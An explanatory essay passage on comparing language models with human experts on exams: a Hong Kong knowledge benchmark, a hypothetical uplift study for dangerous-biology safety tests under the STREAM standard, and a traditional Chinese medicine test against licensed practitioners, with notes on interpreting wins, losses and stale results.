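Ruling out the other explanations makes missing knowledge more likely, but researchers can also look for it directly, for example by training a model on relevant text and retesting it in the same way. On the full Hong Kong benchmark, Llama-3-70B scored 59.2%, while a version trained further on Traditional Chinese text from Taiwan scored 67.4%. The prompt and questions were the same, so the extra training probably supplied some of the missing language or knowledge.

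When Cao and colleagues converted the questions from Traditional to Simplified characters, the average score of the 20 models fell only from 57.0% to 56.7%, so the writing system was not the main problem. But the models were much worse at translating Mandarin into Cantonese than the reverse. Their command of written Cantonese was probably incomplete, which fits their weaker results on the Cantonese questions.

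Another check is to give the model a search engine. If its score rises sharply, as it did in the French trivia study, the model probably lacked facts. If the score hardly changes, the model may have misunderstood the questions or reasoned badly.

Missing knowledge seems to best explain the Hong Kong result, with local experience giving the degree holders a further advantage. DeepSeek-V3 scored 74.8% on the whole benchmark, so it had gaps in its knowledge. But the result is from May 2025, and newer models may not have the same gaps. It is also little evidence about degree holders in other places or on other subjects.

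### When the exam is a safety test

Developers also use human baselines to decide whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by answering questions about dangerous biology. A model that scores below graduates on a test of this knowledge may still pose a risk, because the people who would benefit most from its help are novices, and it can know far more than they do while knowing less than a graduate.

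In an invented example, two models take a test of laboratory knowledge, and novices then take it with and without each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 75% | 75% |
| Model alone | 60% | 90% |
| Novices with web search | 35% | 35% |
| Novices with web search and the model | 55% | 37% |

Model A scores well below graduates but raises novices' scores by 20 points, while Model B easily outscores graduates but hardly helps novices. Novices may not know what to ask Model B, or may be unable to tell which of its answers apply to their problem. The study of online workers who could consult AI showed that people with access to a model do not automatically score as well as the model does.

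Measuring this help requires a human uplift study, which compares people who can use the model with people who have only the usual tools, such as web search. McCaslin and colleagues treat these studies and benchmarks as separate kinds of evidence. Researchers often assign participants to the two groups at random so that they can attribute a difference in results to the model. Even an uplift study would not show whether novices could carry out the work in a laboratory if it tested them on exam questions.

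A benchmark can still be useful as an early warning, particularly if developers decide in advance what each result would mean. Under the STREAM standard, reports should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. If the threshold for concern were the graduates' average, a result could rule out the capability only if the whole interval lay below that average. In the worked example with twelve graduates, the model was four points behind, but the interval extended to six points ahead, so the result would not rule it out.

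A company that wants to advertise its model as better than experts needs a large enough study to prove it. But if "not significantly better than experts" counted as safe, a company would have an incentive to run a small study, since it could get that result by testing three experts on 20 questions. Requiring the upper end of the interval to lie below the threshold would make a small study count against the company.

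The threshold must also depend on the threat. If the concern is that novices could do work that now requires a trained biologist, developers should start investigating well before the model reaches a biologist's score. Comparing the model with novices who can search the web would show roughly when it starts giving correct answers that they could not easily find.

McCaslin and colleagues also warn that a low score may understate a model's abilities. The testers may have prompted it badly, or its safeguards may have made it refuse to answer. Most exams count a refusal as a wrong answer, but someone who later gets around the safeguards would have access to the model's knowledge. Developers therefore need to test a version without the safeguards, or at least report refusals separately.

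A finding that models fall short of graduates can also go out of date quickly. For the test of everyday Taiwanese knowledge, the researchers chose questions on which seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. They fixed the list of models in late August 2026. By mid-October, 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard scored above that range, with the best at 91.6%. Reports of such a finding should therefore name the models tested, and developers should repeat the test for each new model.

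### What a win over people leaves open

The same questions apply when a model beats degree holders. The win may be luck, the degree holders may have studied a different subject, or the model may have already seen the answers. Even a large win over people trained in the field can be hard to interpret.

The best model's 21.8-point lead over practitioners in *TCMQA* seems hard to dispute. The comparison used 4,801 questions, too many for luck to explain a lead that large. All 101 practitioners were licensed, three of them answered each question, and the model led in all ten areas of the field.

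The practitioners spent a median of 23.5 seconds per question, and each had about 150 questions to answer. They scored lowest on regulations (50.9%), which candidates learn for the licensing exam and may later forget, and highest on diagnosis (73.0%), which they do every day. The best model led by 37 points on regulations and about 15 on diagnosis, so part of its lead probably reflects how long ago the practitioners had studied for the exam. Some of the questions also came from past exam papers on the web, which the models may have seen in training.

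The study supports the claim that the model answers licensing questions correctly more often than practitioners who have not revised for the exam. It does not show that the model would treat patients better, or that a patient who asked it for advice would get the right treatment. It also does not show that the treatments work, because the answer key only records what the profession teaches.

The practitioners still knew things that the model did not. Their majority vote was right and the best model was wrong on 8.4% of the questions, and both were wrong on another 4.8%. The practitioners therefore correctly answered about 64% of the questions the model missed, almost the same as their 65% on all the questions, so those questions were about as hard for them as the rest.

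Agreement between practitioners and models was close to zero for all 29 models, which is unusual. In the Spanish exams and other studies, questions that were hard for people tended to be at least slightly harder for models. Memorising the exam papers could produce this pattern, but many of the 29 models did too badly for that to be likely. An error in matching the practitioners' answers to the models' answers would also produce it, so the finding needs checking.

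If the result holds up, practitioners and the model would work well together. At least one of them was right on 95% of the questions, compared with 87% for the model alone. To reach 95%, though, someone would have to know which of them to believe whenever they disagreed, and the model was right in almost four out of five of those cases.
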